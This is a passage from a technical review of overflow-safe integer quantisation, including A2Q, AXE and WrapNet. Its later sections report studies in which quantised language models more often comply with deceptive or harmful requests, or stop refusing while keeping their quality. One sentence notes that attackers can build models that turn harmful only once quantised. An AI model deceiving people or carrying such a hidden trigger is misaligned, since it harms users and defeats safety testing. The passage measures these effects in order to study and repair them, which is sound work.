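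This percentage can't serve as an estimate for int8 networks. One out-of-range value often destroys an encrypted network's whole output, while an ordinary network may still give the right answer after a wrapped sum. Setting a numerical limit from sample inputs is risky for int8 networks too.

Testing on a different dataset doesn't always reveal overflow either. Kern and colleagues tested two image classifiers with ranges set on CIFAR-10 and found no overflow on the unaltered images of a newer test set, CIFAR-10.1. They then searched for small rotations and slight noise that would push values out of range. They succeeded on 0.10% of the images with the smaller classifier and 46.70% with the larger one.

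## Quantisation methods that prevent or tolerate overflow

An accuracy test can miss overflow that only unusual inputs cause, so the methods for making narrow accumulators usable differ most in what they guarantee for untested inputs. Some constrain the weights so that no input can cause overflow. Others make overflow rare on expected inputs, or train the network to stay accurate even when its sums wrap.

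### Limits built into training

A dot product fits in its accumulator for every possible input if the l1 norm of its weights is small enough. A2Q builds this limit into quantisation-aware training. The developer chooses the accumulator width first, and the network learns weights that fit it. To do this, Colbert and colleagues write the weights of each output channel as

w = g · v / ‖v‖₁

Here v is a list of trainable numbers. Dividing it by its own l1 norm gives a list whose magnitudes add up to 1, so the trainable number g is the l1 norm of the weights. Training can adjust both, but A2Q keeps g at or below

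s_w · (2^(P−1) − 1) / x_max

where s_w is the weight scale and x_max is the largest magnitude an activation integer can have. Each output channel has its own accumulator, so each has its own g and its own limit.

Rounding the weights to integers could break the limit again. Suppose the accumulator has 16 bits, the activations are unsigned 8-bit integers, and a channel's four weights are 50.6, 40.6, 20.6 and 16.1 integer steps. Their norm is 127.9, just within the limit of about 128. Rounding to the nearest integer gives 51, 41, 21 and 16, which add up to 129. If every activation is 255, the total is 32,895, but the accumulator can hold only 32,767. A2Q therefore rounds towards zero, which gives 50, 40, 20 and 16 and a largest total of 32,130. Rounding this way never increases a magnitude, so the integer weights stay within the limit.

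As a side effect, A2Q sets every weight smaller than one quantisation step to zero. In a channel with 4,096 weights and a norm limit of 128, that is nearly all of them. Training can concentrate the limited norm in the weights that matter most. Networks converted after training don't get this adjustment, and Colbert and colleagues found that A2Q gives poor results on them.

With A2Q and 16-bit accumulators, most of the small image classifiers and image-enlarging networks tested lost less than 1% of their performance. On average, the networks kept 99.2% of their floating-point performance with up to 92% of their weights at zero. On FPGAs, where a narrower accumulator directly saves circuitry, A2Q reduced resource use by up to a factor of 2.3 compared with 32-bit accumulators.

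A developer could get the same guarantee by using fewer bits for the weights and activations until the data-type bound fits, but this lowers accuracy much more than A2Q does. The A2Q+ paper compares the two approaches on MobileNetV1, which scores 92.43% on CIFAR-10 in floating point. With 3-bit weights and activations, the data-type bound guarantees that the network's sums fit in 17 bits, but accuracy is 62.2%. A2Q gives 92.2% at the same accumulator width.

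### A looser limit and a better start

A2Q+ uses the larger limit that applies when the weights sum to zero. To make them sum to zero before rounding, Colbert and colleagues subtract the mean of v and then divide by its norm. Rounding changes the sum slightly, but the guarantee still holds because the largest possible total depends on the separate sums of the positive and negative weights, and rounding towards zero can't increase the magnitude of either.

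The new method also changes how training begins. If a trained network's weights exceed the limit, A2Q shrinks them all by the same factor, and rounding then turns most of them into zeros. The new method instead subtracts the same amount from every weight's magnitude, setting a weight to zero if the result would be negative. This gives the set of weights within the limit that is closest to the original, and it keeps the large weights mostly intact.

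Both changes matter more as the accumulator gets narrower. In the standard trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, about half the output channels already meet the 16-bit limit, but fewer than 10% meet the 12-bit limit. The table shows results for a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with 4-bit weights and activations. With a 32-bit accumulator and no limit, it scored 75.9%, and 25.8% of its weights were zero.

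| Accumulator | A2Q accuracy | A2Q zero weights | A2Q+ accuracy | A2Q+ zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 76.0% | 56.1% | 76.0% | 44.0% |
| 14 bits | 73.8% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| 12 bits | 55.0% | 90.7% | 72.0% | 84.4% |

At 16 bits the guarantee does not reduce accuracy, although it roughly doubles the number of zero weights. At 12 bits A2Q loses 21 percentage points and A2Q+ loses about 4. Most of that difference comes from the better starting weights, since A2Q reached 66.7% with them. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the looser limit improved accuracy more than the starting weights did. Accuracy at 12 bits was 35.5% with A2Q, 42.7% with A2Q and the new starting weights, and 56.4% with A2Q+, which is still a loss of about 14 points.

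These results depend on the 4-bit activations. With a 12-bit accumulator, the A2Q+ limit on the norm is about 273 for unsigned 4-bit activations but would be 16 for 8-bit ones. Colbert and colleagues found that the best activation width falls as the accumulator narrows, so some of the precision lost in quantisation is due to meeting the guarantee against overflow.

### Language models that are already trained

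Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Colbert and colleagues designed AXE to provide the same guarantee against overflow for models that are already trained. AXE extends algorithms such as OPTQ and GPFQ, which quantise one weight at a time and adjust for the errors made so far. These adjustments tend to produce large weights, so the weights' total magnitude quickly reaches the limit that the guarantee depends on.

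AXE first shrinks the weights a little. It then keeps two running totals, one for the positive weights it has already fixed and one for the negative weights. With unsigned 8-bit activations and a 16-bit accumulator, each can reach 128. If the positive weights so far add up to 125, the next weight can be at most 3, even if the algorithm would have chosen 6. The limits include a margin for rounding, so AXE can round to the nearest integer. This matters a great deal without retraining. On a language model with 125 million parameters and 20-bit accumulators, AXE with GPFQ reached a perplexity of 31.9, against 165.2 when it rounded towards zero. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

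A 16-bit accumulator is still much too narrow for the long sums in a language model. AXE therefore splits each sum into tiles of 128 products and limits the total magnitude of the weights in each tile, so that the tile's sum fits in a 16-bit inner accumulator. The weights in a tile can then have an average magnitude of 2, which is reasonable for 4-bit weights that go up to 7. If a single 16-bit accumulator held a sum of 4,096 products, the average would have to be about 0.06.

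Colbert and colleagues compared splitting the sum across inner accumulators with using a single accumulator, on a one-billion-parameter language model quantised with GPFQ. The model's perplexity was 12.3 with 32-bit inner accumulators and 12.7 with 16-bit ones. With one 16-bit accumulator for the whole sum, it was 32,601, which means the model had stopped working.

They also applied AXE to Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results with OPTQ after the activations were rotated to spread out their outliers. The last column is the average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

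| Weights and activations | Inner accumulator | Perplexity | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | None | 6.5 | 62.4% |
| 4-bit and 8-bit | 32 bits | 6.9 | 59.7% |
| 4-bit and 8-bit, with AXE | 16 bits | 7.1 | 59.3% |
| 4-bit and 4-bit | 16 bits | 7.8 | 56.1% |

The last two rows both guarantee that no tile overflows, but AXE increases perplexity less. Most of AXE's loss relative to floating point comes from quantisation itself, which raises perplexity from 6.5 to 6.9 before the accumulator is narrowed. According to the paper's abstract, AXE keeps up to 98% of the floating-point model's perplexity, but in the results section the 98% is relative to the quantised model with 32-bit accumulators, and the figure relative to floating point is 92%.

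Larger models lose less performance when accumulators are narrow. In the Pythia family of language models, 16-bit inner accumulators raised perplexity from 56.8 to 76.4 at 70 million parameters but only from 7.9 to 8.0 at 12 billion. A larger model has more weights, while the budget for each tile stays the same.

### Fewer overflows on expected inputs

Overflow-aware quantisation, from Xie and colleagues, aims to allow 16-bit accumulators by using only part of the 8-bit range. Each layer has a factor, α, that multiplies its scale. The integers run from −128 to 127 when α is 1, and from −32 to 31 when it is 4. Every 10 or 50 training steps, the software computes the layer's sums with a 16-bit accumulator and counts the overflows. It raises α if there are any and lowers it slightly if there are none, so α settles near the smallest value at which the training images cause no overflow. For most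 layers' activations, α settled between 2 and 4, which corresponds to 6 or 7 bits.

MobileNetV2 lost little accuracy, scoring 71.64% on ImageNet, compared with 71.80% in floating point and 70.90% with ordinary 8-bit training and 32-bit accumulators. Xie and colleagues report that inference became about twice as fast, but they were comparing their own software with TensorFlow Lite. When they added their method to an existing engine, MobileNetV1 ran about 1.4 times as fast on two cheap Arm chips.

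A2Q limits the weights so that even the worst possible image cannot cause overflow. Xie and colleagues instead fitted their factors to the training images, and they saw some overflow on test images. Unfamiliar images could cause more, because the method does not limit the size of the sums.

*PQS (Prune, Quantize, and Sort)* (Natesh and Kung, 2025) prunes the network in floating point, quantises it, and sorts the products before adding them. Its N:M pruning keeps a fixed number of weights in every group of M. This shortens the sums, so fewer final totals are too large for the register. Sorting addresses cases where the final total fits but a partial sum would not.

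Sorting helps only if the register saturates and the final total fits in it. A saturating register loses any excess partway through a sum, while a wrapping register gives the correct total in any order if that total fits. On wrapping hardware, a developer could therefore keep the pruning and leave out the sorting.

Sorting also takes time. Natesh and Kung simulated the slowdown for their related method, Alternating Greedy Schedules, which alternates between positive and negative products. Their simulated processor normally adds eight products per cycle, but only one when it has to choose the order, so the method starts reordering only after a sum first reaches the accumulator's limit. With accumulators of 14 or more bits, this barely slowed MobileNetV2, but with 12 or 13 bits, inference took up to 2.5 times as long. The networks kept their accuracy with accumulators about four bits narrower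 than they needed when every overflow was clipped.

### Training a network to work with wraparound

WrapNet takes the opposite approach and makes wraparound part of the function that the network learns. Plain wraparound is hard to train with because the result jumps from one end of the range to the other. Ni and colleagues smooth out the jump with an activation function that they apply to the wrapped sum, m. With H = 2^(P−1), it is

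- f(m) = m, if m is between −kH/(k+1) and kH/(k+1)
- f(m) = kH − km, if m is larger than that
- f(m) = −kH − km, if m is smaller

The constant k sets how steeply the function returns to zero near the ends of the range. For an 8-bit accumulator and k = 2, the function leaves sums between about −85 and 85 unchanged and maps the rest closer to zero.

| True sum | Value in the register | Output of the function |
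|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 56 |
| 127 | 127 | 2 |
| 128 | −128 | 0 |
| 150 | −106 | −44 |

When the sum goes from 127 to 128, the output changes by 2, while the value in the 8-bit register changes by 255. The function repeats every 256, so a sum of 150 gives −44 whether the accumulator has 8 bits or 32. The network loses some information because sums of 56 and 100 give the same output, but it learns weights that work despite this.

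In tests on CIFAR-10 with 1-bit weights, k = 2 gave the highest accuracy, 90.52%, while k = 10 gave 89.16%. Ni and colleagues also varied how many neurons overflowed at the start of fine-tuning by making the activation steps finer or coarser.

| Neurons that overflow at the start | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.07% |
| 5% | 90.52% |
| 10% | 89.92% |
| 20% | 88.25% |
| 30% | 85.30% |
| 40% | 36.11% |
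| 50% | Training failed |

Ni and colleagues write that accuracy suffers significantly once more than 10% of neurons overflow, but their figures show it declining slowly from there and collapsing between 30% and 40%. In this test, allowing 5% of neurons to overflow improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point over using activations coarse enough to prevent any overflow. Adding a penalty on sums that are too large raised the best accuracy to 90.81%.

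Ni and colleagues also adapted WrapNet to processors without vector instructions, where carries spill between sums packed into one register. With these carries, an unadapted network did no better than guessing. They trained the network so that the number of carries into each neuron hardly varied between images, which let them subtract the expected number afterwards. The network then worked well, even though each neuron received 384 stray carries on average. Accuracy reached 89.43% when they used this training only in the layers where the number of carries already varied little, and put an empty bit between sums in the other layers.

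A network trained this way depends on the hardware wrapping sums that overflow. On a saturating register, a sum of 150 would stop at 127, and the function would give 2 instead of −44. Colbert and colleagues object to this dependence in the AXE paper because overflow behaviour varies between platforms. WrapNet also has no guarantees for unfamiliar inputs. It computes the same function on every input, but it hasn't been trained to handle inputs that make far more sums wrap than the training images did.

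### Scaling down the values between layers

Hamadouche and Hussain's method, Lyapunov projection, can scale down the stored values that each layer passes to the next. In their experiments, these values wrapped if they left the range from −4 to 4. For each image, they calculate the average of the squared values after a layer and call it the energy. If the energy is higher than in the previous layer, or above a fixed maximum, they multiply all the values by the same factor to reduce it. They set the maximum at 1.2 times the 99th percentile of the training images' starting energy. The method is named after a tool that engineers use to prove that a system stays stable.

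With the scaling, models that had failed when trained with wrapping worked at 6 bits and above, but at 4 bits accuracy stayed near chance. At 8 bits, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 10.88% to 85.80%, and the share of activations that overflowed fell from 13.92% to 0.008%. In floating point, where nothing overflows, the same scaling lowered accuracy from 89.15% to 86.95%. The scaling was active for nearly every image, so it is in effect a permanent change to the network.

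The method doesn't guarantee against overflow, because it limits the average energy and single values can still go out of range. It also acts after the values have wrapped, so if 4.1 has become −3.9, scaling reduces the magnitude but doesn't correct the sign. Most of the benefit comes from giving the next layer smaller values, which makes further overflow less likely.

### Low voltage and the usable width of an accumulator

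The number of bits in an accumulator can also depend on how fast the chip runs. Lowering a chip's supply voltage saves power but slows its circuits. When an accumulator adds a number, carries may have to travel from the lowest bits to the highest, and if the next clock tick comes before they arrive, the top bits are wrong.

Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, simulated this in an int8 accelerator with 24-bit accumulators. At its normal 0.7 volts the chip can run at 2 GHz with all 24 bits. At 0.5 volts, the number of reliable bits depends on the clock speed:

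| Clock speed at 0.5 volts | Reliable bits |
|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | 24 |
| 1.4 GHz | 19 |
| 1.8 GHz | 14 |
| 2.0 GHz | 11 |

When Maras and colleagues inserted these errors into ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 0%. Nearly all the errors were in the top seven bits when there were no manufacturing differences, but small differences caused errors from about the 12th bit upwards. Two chips of the same design could therefore have different numbers of reliable bits.

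Maras and colleagues have the chip ignore the unreliable bits and train the network to work without them. They start most layers at 4-bit precision, prune the weights, then add a training penalty for any output channel whose l1 norm is above the A2Q+ limit. The penalty doesn't guarantee that every channel will meet the limit, so they check each layer and run the chip more slowly for layers that still exceed it. A layer that needs 19 bits, for example, would run at 1.4 GHz.

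On average, the method used 39% less energy than running at 0.7 volts and 2 GHz, while the image classifiers lost less than 1% of their accuracy. Much of the saving comes from the lower voltage alone, since the method saved only 12% to 20% compared with running at 0.5 volts and a safe 1 GHz.

The method uses A2Q+'s limit, but the guarantee now depends on the clock speed as well as the weights. A layer that is safe at 1.4 GHz could produce wrong outputs if the clock were raised to 2 GHz, even with the same model file and chip.

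### Guarantees or estimates

Colbert and colleagues prefer a guarantee to an estimate because developers often don't know what inputs a model will receive, and because relying on estimates can create vulnerabilities. They cite Baier, Jöhren and Seebacher's *Challenges in the Deployment and Operation of Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) in support.

That source supports the first reason better than the second. Baier and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners about the difficulties companies have running machine learning. Their abstract lists data drift (changes in a model's inputs over time) among the key issues. Drift is a good reason to distrust an overflow rate measured before release, but the abstract doesn't mention overflow or security vulnerabilities.

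Kern and colleagues' work on encrypted networks provides better evidence for the second reason. For one classifier, they searched for slight rotations and noise that would push values out of range, and succeeded on nearly half the images. An attacker who has a model's weights can also work out which activations would maximise a given sum, and in the first layer may be able to supply them directly. This is harder in deeper layers, because the attacker controls only the network's input and the earlier layers restrict what the later ones receive.

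Natesh and Kung's reply to Colbert and colleagues also concerns that restriction. They argue that strict limits on the weights are unnecessary for narrow accumulators and may reduce accuracy. A worst-case bound allows for combinations of activations that the network may never produce. In Chen's int8 language models, the largest total fitted in 23 bits, while a guarantee based only on the number formats required 29. In Natesh and Kung's comparison on CIFAR-10, pruning and reordering allowed narrower accumulators than A2Q did.

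The capacity lost to a guarantee against overflow depends on the accumulator's width. For ResNet-50 with 4-bit weights and activations, the guarantee did not reduce accuracy with a 16-bit accumulator, but reduced it by about four points with a 12-bit one. Natesh and Kung's alternative also gives up capacity, since roughly 80% to 95% of the weights in their pruned networks are zero. However, these zeros follow a regular pattern, so hardware can skip them more easily than the scattered zeros that A2Q produces.

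Anyone with the model file can check a guarantee against overflow by adding up the weights, without any test data. According to the AXE paper, developers of some inference libraries that can use 16-bit tile sums turn the option off if they see too many overflows in testing. That decision is reliable only if the test inputs are representative.

But the guarantee holds only if the software adds the products as the method assumes. AXE's limit allows the sum of each tile of 128 products to reach 32,640, so if a kernel added 256 products in the same 16-bit register, the sum could reach 65,280 and overflow. The limit also covers only products of a weight and an activation. In attention, a language model multiplies activations by other activations, and the sums of those products need a separate bound.

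A method that prevents overflow can change the network more than ordinary quantisation does. At 12 bits, A2Q+ leaves ResNet-50 with 84.4% of its weights at zero. The network's sums can't overflow, but it may make different mistakes from the full-precision model.

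## How far safety results carry over when no sum overflows

If no sum overflows, an int8 layer adds its products exactly. The model can still behave differently from the full-precision original, because rounding has changed its weights and often its activations. If rounding alone can raise the rate of harmful answers by ten percentage points, a rise of that size in an int8 model is not evidence of overflow.

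Most researchers who measure how far safety results carry over to quantised models use weight-only or simulated quantisation. Neither involves an integer accumulator, so their results show how rounding affects safety but don't test integer sums.

### One model at four precisions

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, in its 16-bit format and in three quantised versions. The tests included DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model complies with requests to deceive, and SORRY-Bench, which measures how often it fulfils unsafe requests. Each version answered 300 items per test, and another language model judged the answers.

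The percentages below are the published results. The 95% intervals for the change from 16-bit are calculated from them, treating each version's answers as a separate sample.

| Version | Complied with deceptive requests | Change in points | Fulfilled unsafe requests | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 42.67% | | 14.67% | |
| INT8 | 47.00% | +4.3 (−3.6 to 12.3) | 13.33% | −1.3 (−6.9 to 4.2) |
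| AWQ, 4-bit | 45.33% | +2.7 (−5.3 to 10.6) | 11.00% | −3.7 (−9.0 to 1.7) |
| INT4 | 53.67% | +11.0 (3.1 to 18.9) | 19.00% | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.3) |

Only the rise in deception at INT4 is larger than sampling error would explain. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000, so it remains statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons in the table.

The INT8 results are inconclusive, because they are consistent both with a model slightly safer than the original and with one that complies with deceptive requests 12 percentage points more often. The uncertainty may be smaller if all four versions answered the same 300 prompts, because the same prompt tends to get the same kind of answer from each version. The INT8 version gave 13 more deceptive answers than the original. That difference would exceed sampling error if no more than 43 answers changed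 in total, for example if 28 became deceptive and 15 stopped being deceptive. Agnihotri and colleagues report only the totals for each version, not how many answers changed.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that both safety tests show significant degradation. For unsafe requests, the 300-item test doesn't support this, but a second run does. On 426 prompts, with a judge model trained for SORRY-Bench, fulfilment rose by 8.2 points (1.7 to 14.8), from 35.92% in 16-bit to 44.13% in INT4. The 16-bit rate was more than twice the 14.67% from the first run, which they attribute to the change of judge. A harmful-answer rate therefore means little on its own, and a comparison between precisions needs the same judge for both.

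A higher fulfilment rate doesn't always mean that a model has become more willing to help with harm. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, fulfilment rose from 56.67% in 16-bit to 77.56% in INT4, but 42% of the INT4 answers were highly repetitive, compared with about 3% in 16-bit. Asked for the meanest possible insult, the model repeated itself about "insinuating". A model this degraded writes poorly as well as refusing less often, so an ordinary quality check would probably catch it.

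All the quantised versions used weight-only quantisation. "INT8" here means the weights are stored in 8 bits, so these results do not describe int8 inference.

### Models that keep their quality and stop refusing

Failures that a quality check misses are a greater risk. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (June 2026) looked for them in 51 combinations of model and format. It covers six models with up to about seven billion parameters, each in several llama.cpp formats, plus eleven 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. It tested each combination with 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety.

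In nine combinations, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved while refusals of harmful requests dropped by at least 10. A tenth narrowly missed the quality limit. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ versions, including these:

| Model and method | Change in quality score (BERTScore) | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 points | −68.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.27 points | −61.82 points |
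| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 points | −55.45 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 points | −22.73 points |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.26 points | −12.27 points |

BERTScore measures how closely a model's answer matches a reference answer in meaning. A model can score higher on it while no longer refusing requests it used to refuse, because BERTScore and refusals are tested on different prompts.

Neither sampling error nor the choice of judge can explain these losses. The drops in refusals for these ten combinations are all multiples of 1/220, so each version apparently answered 220 such prompts. With 220 prompts, a change of more than about 9 points exceeds sampling error whatever the original rate. When a second language model relabelled 11,470 answers, its labels matched the first model's on 89.9% of them, and all ten combinations stayed in the same category.

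Refusals changed much less in the llama.cpp formats, whose names give the approximate number of bits per weight. The table shows the largest change in either direction, based on the judge model's labels.

| Format | Models | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 points |
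| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.82 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.36 points |

Safety results carried over well at 5 to 8 bits. At 4 bits, the largest change was under 3 points in one format and over 50 in two others, so bit width alone is a poor guide to whether results will carry over. The quantisation method may not be the only cause of this difference, because the AWQ and GPTQ versions also ran in different software.

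The cause of the collapses remains unclear. In language models, refusal depends partly on a direction in the space of internal activations. That direction hardly changed in the AWQ and GPTQ versions, where its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every case, even when refusals had collapsed. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of versions that still refused. None of the four internal measurements in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* identified the dangerous versions, so a direct test of refusals is hard to replace.

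AWQ and GPTQ quantise only the weights, so the largest failures occurred without any integer accumulator. The llama.cpp versions may have used one, since llama.cpp can also quantise activations as it runs, but they did not test overflow. In Q8_0, for example, each integer sum covers 32 products and is at most 524,288 in magnitude, about 1/4,000 of the 32-bit limit.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning together

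Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report even higher rates in *Q-resafe*, but part of the increase has other causes. They quantised Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Before quantisation, the rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama's rate was 42.4% in the main results.

These two Llama figures come from different tests. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues also varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks each token, which weakens refusals even in full precision. A fair comparison uses the same setting for every version:

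| Setting (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | 16-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

At matched settings, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and by 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma. The paper's text gives 7.3 points as the largest increase for Llama, but that figure is for the first row only.

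The 8-bit column is surprising because that model was nearly as unsafe as the 4-bit one. With 8 bits, the steps between weight values are about 16 times finer than with 4, so the model should stay much closer to the original. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, 8-bit weights barely affected refusals. Some other difference between the 16-bit and AWQ runs may have contributed to the result here.

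The other three methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. With harmless examples and 4 bits, harmful requests to Llama succeeded 16.9% to 42.3% of the time. With examples designed to weaken its safety, the range was 71.2% to 85.3%. Using 8 bits instead of 4 lowered the rates with harmless examples by less than 2 percentage points, which suggests that fine-tuning caused most of the loss of safety. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals in a full-precision model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of quantisation because it does not include a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same examples.

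The loss of safety can be reversed. The Q-resafe repair method trains the quantised model to prefer the original model's answers and changes only the weights that matter most for safety. It lowered the rate for a 4-bit Llama from 42.2% to 1.8%. For AWQ, keeping those weights in 16 bits was enough, without training, to lower the rate at a top-p of 0.7 from 42.4% to 25.0%, almost exactly the 16-bit model's rate.

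AWQ, AQLM and QLoRA quantise only weights, while LLM-QAT trains with simulated quantisation. These results therefore provide no evidence about integer accumulators either.

### Where safety holds or improves

Several studies have found little or no loss of safety from moderate quantisation. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews conflicting results. A 2024 study it cites found that moderate quantisation sometimes made models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while more aggressive quantisation made them more vulnerable. Another found that quantised models were better at resisting attacks copied from other models but easier to attack directly.

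Their own experiments include two methods that quantise both weights and activations to 8 bits. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded from two sets of English prompts, Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI.

| Model and test | Full precision | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Do-Not-Answer | 6.07% | 5.57% | 6.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HEx-PHI | 9.67% | 8.67% | 10.33% |
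| Qwen2.5 7B, Do-Not-Answer | 3.20% | 3.30% | 3.55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HEx-PHI | 12.67% | 12.67% | 15.33% |
| Gemma 7B, Do-Not-Answer | 5.43% | 7.67% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B, HEx-PHI | 9.33% | 9.67% | 100% |

For Llama and Qwen, every change is within sampling error. The largest, on HEx-PHI with SmoothQuant, is 8 answers out of 300. Gemma's rise of 2.2 points with LLM.int8() is borderline on its own, but three other methods raised the same rate by 2.3 to 2.9 points, so the rise may be real.

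Gemma scored 100% with SmoothQuant because the classifiers counted its invalid or irrelevant text as harmful, not because it complied with every harmful request. Al Hakim and colleagues attribute the breakdown to outliers, sudden very large activations that Gemma's design is prone to. The products can't overflow a 32-bit accumulator at this layer depth, though a developer who saw only the 100% might suspect that they had.

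English tests may understate the loss of safety. On another set of harmful prompts, LLM.int8() hardly changed Llama's share of safe answers in English (83.28% to 83.07%), but lowered it from 31.85% to 28.25% in Arabic. GPTQ at 4 bits lowered the Arabic share to 15.34%, less than half the original.

LLM.int8() is built around 8-bit integer multiplication, so its results probably come from true int8 inference. It keeps the few largest activations in 16 bits, which avoids the problem that broke Gemma under SmoothQuant. Researchers run SmoothQuant both on integer kernels and in simulation, and the 8-bit label doesn't show which they used.

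Developers can also choose the rounding to help preserve safety. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, quantised weights and activations to only 4 bits. Their method steers the quantised model towards the safety-trained version and away from the version before safety training. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6% in full precision, 57.5% with the best existing method and 60.1% with theirs. On Qwen2 7B, their method beat the best existing one by only 0.3 points. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises the safe option, so these scores may not predict whether it refuses a harmful request.

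Quantisation can leave a model safer than before. In *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on data with 5% harmful examples gave harmful answers to 40.38% of test prompts. After conversion to 8-bit weights and activations with the paper's method, the rate was 7.88%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. Unlike ordinary rounding, the method also pushes the activations for harmful prompts away from those for harmless ones, and this produced the improvement. A full-precision safety test of this model would have overstated the danger of the released version, whereas the usual concern is that such tests understate it.

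Both methods use simulated quantisation to find their settings. The safety scores measure the effect of the chosen rounding, so they apply to a device only if its integer kernel reproduces that rounding.

Another gain is harder to explain. Al Hakim and colleagues kept the 60% of Llama's weights that mattered most for fairness and safety in 16 bits and quantised the rest with AWQ. The share of safe answers in Korean rose from 15.24% in full precision to 66.14%. Keeping weights at their original values should bring a model closer to the original, so it can't by itself explain this increase.

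An attacker can also make a model that behaves harmfully once quantised but not in full precision.

### Two int8 kernels that never agreed

In the comparisons so far, the weights or activations changed. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen changed only the kernel, using true int8 inference in which no sum came close to overflowing.

One kernel came from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, and the other from Triton, a compiler that generates GPU code. In the largest run, the 1.7-billion-parameter model continued 64 passages of encyclopedia text by 256 tokens each. None of the 64 continuations matched, and random sampling can't explain this because the model always chose the highest-scoring token.

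The differences began in the epilogue. One kernel might multiply the total by the token's scale and then by the channel's scale, while another might multiply the two scales together first. The results can differ in the last digit in 32-bit floating point.

The final rounding usually removes this difference but occasionally enlarges it. The next bfloat16 value above 1 is 1.0078125, and the midpoint between the two is 1.00390625. If one kernel gets 1.0039061 and the other 1.0039064, the first rounds down to 1 and the second rounds up to 1.0078125, which increases the difference from 0.0000003 to 0.0078125.

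With identical inputs, about 5 outputs in a million differed. The model's int8 layers produce 573,440 outputs per token, so about three would differ for each token. Later layers then receive slightly different activations, some of which round to different integers, so their sums also differ even though they are computed exactly.

### When a small difference changes a token

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose "however" scores 18.20 and "but" scores 18.15. If the other kernel lowers the first score by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04, "but" now has the highest score. With a margin of 5, the same shift would not change which token scores highest.

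To measure how often this happens, Chen ran both kernels on the same text and compared their top-ranked next tokens at each of 16,384 positions. Because the text was fixed, one difference couldn't cause others by changing what came next. The tokens differed at 769 positions, or 4.7%. Among the tenth of positions with the smallest margins, they differed at 34%, and they never differed where the margin was above about 9.

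A token disagreement rate of 4.7% is enough to make long texts diverge, because after the first different token the model is continuing a different text. If every token had a 4.7% chance of differing, independently of the others, two continuations of 256 tokens would match about once in 220,000 attempts. This figure is rough because real disagreements cluster where margins are small, but it makes 0 matches out of 64 unsurprising.

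Using the same kernel doesn't guarantee the same tokens either. Chen generated text one token at a time, then processed the finished text in one pass with the same kernel. The highest-ranked token in that pass differed from the generated one in 8.6% of cases, which is more than the difference between the two kernels.

Integer sums still make a model more reproducible than floating-point sums do. Chen also compared two kernels for FP8, where rounding during the sum depends on the order of addition. As the reduction depth grew from 512 to 32,768, the share of outputs that differed between the kernels rose from 8% to 53%. For int8, the share stayed between 2 and 8 in a million.

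### Different text, same safety rate

Two versions of a model can word every answer differently and be equally safe. A refusal that begins "I can't help with that" counts the same as one that begins "I'm sorry". A safety rate changes only when the number of answers that become unsafe differs from the number that become safe. If ten answers out of 300 become unsafe and ten others become safe, the rate stays the same.

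Chen measured agreement between texts and ran no safety tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the kernel changes how often a model refuses. Changing the kernel seems less likely than quantisation itself to alter the refusal rate by a large amount. The two kernels differ only in how they round results close to a midpoint, which doesn't obviously favour compliance over refusal. Quantisation permanently changes the weights, and the same change affects every prompt, so it can push many answers in one direction.

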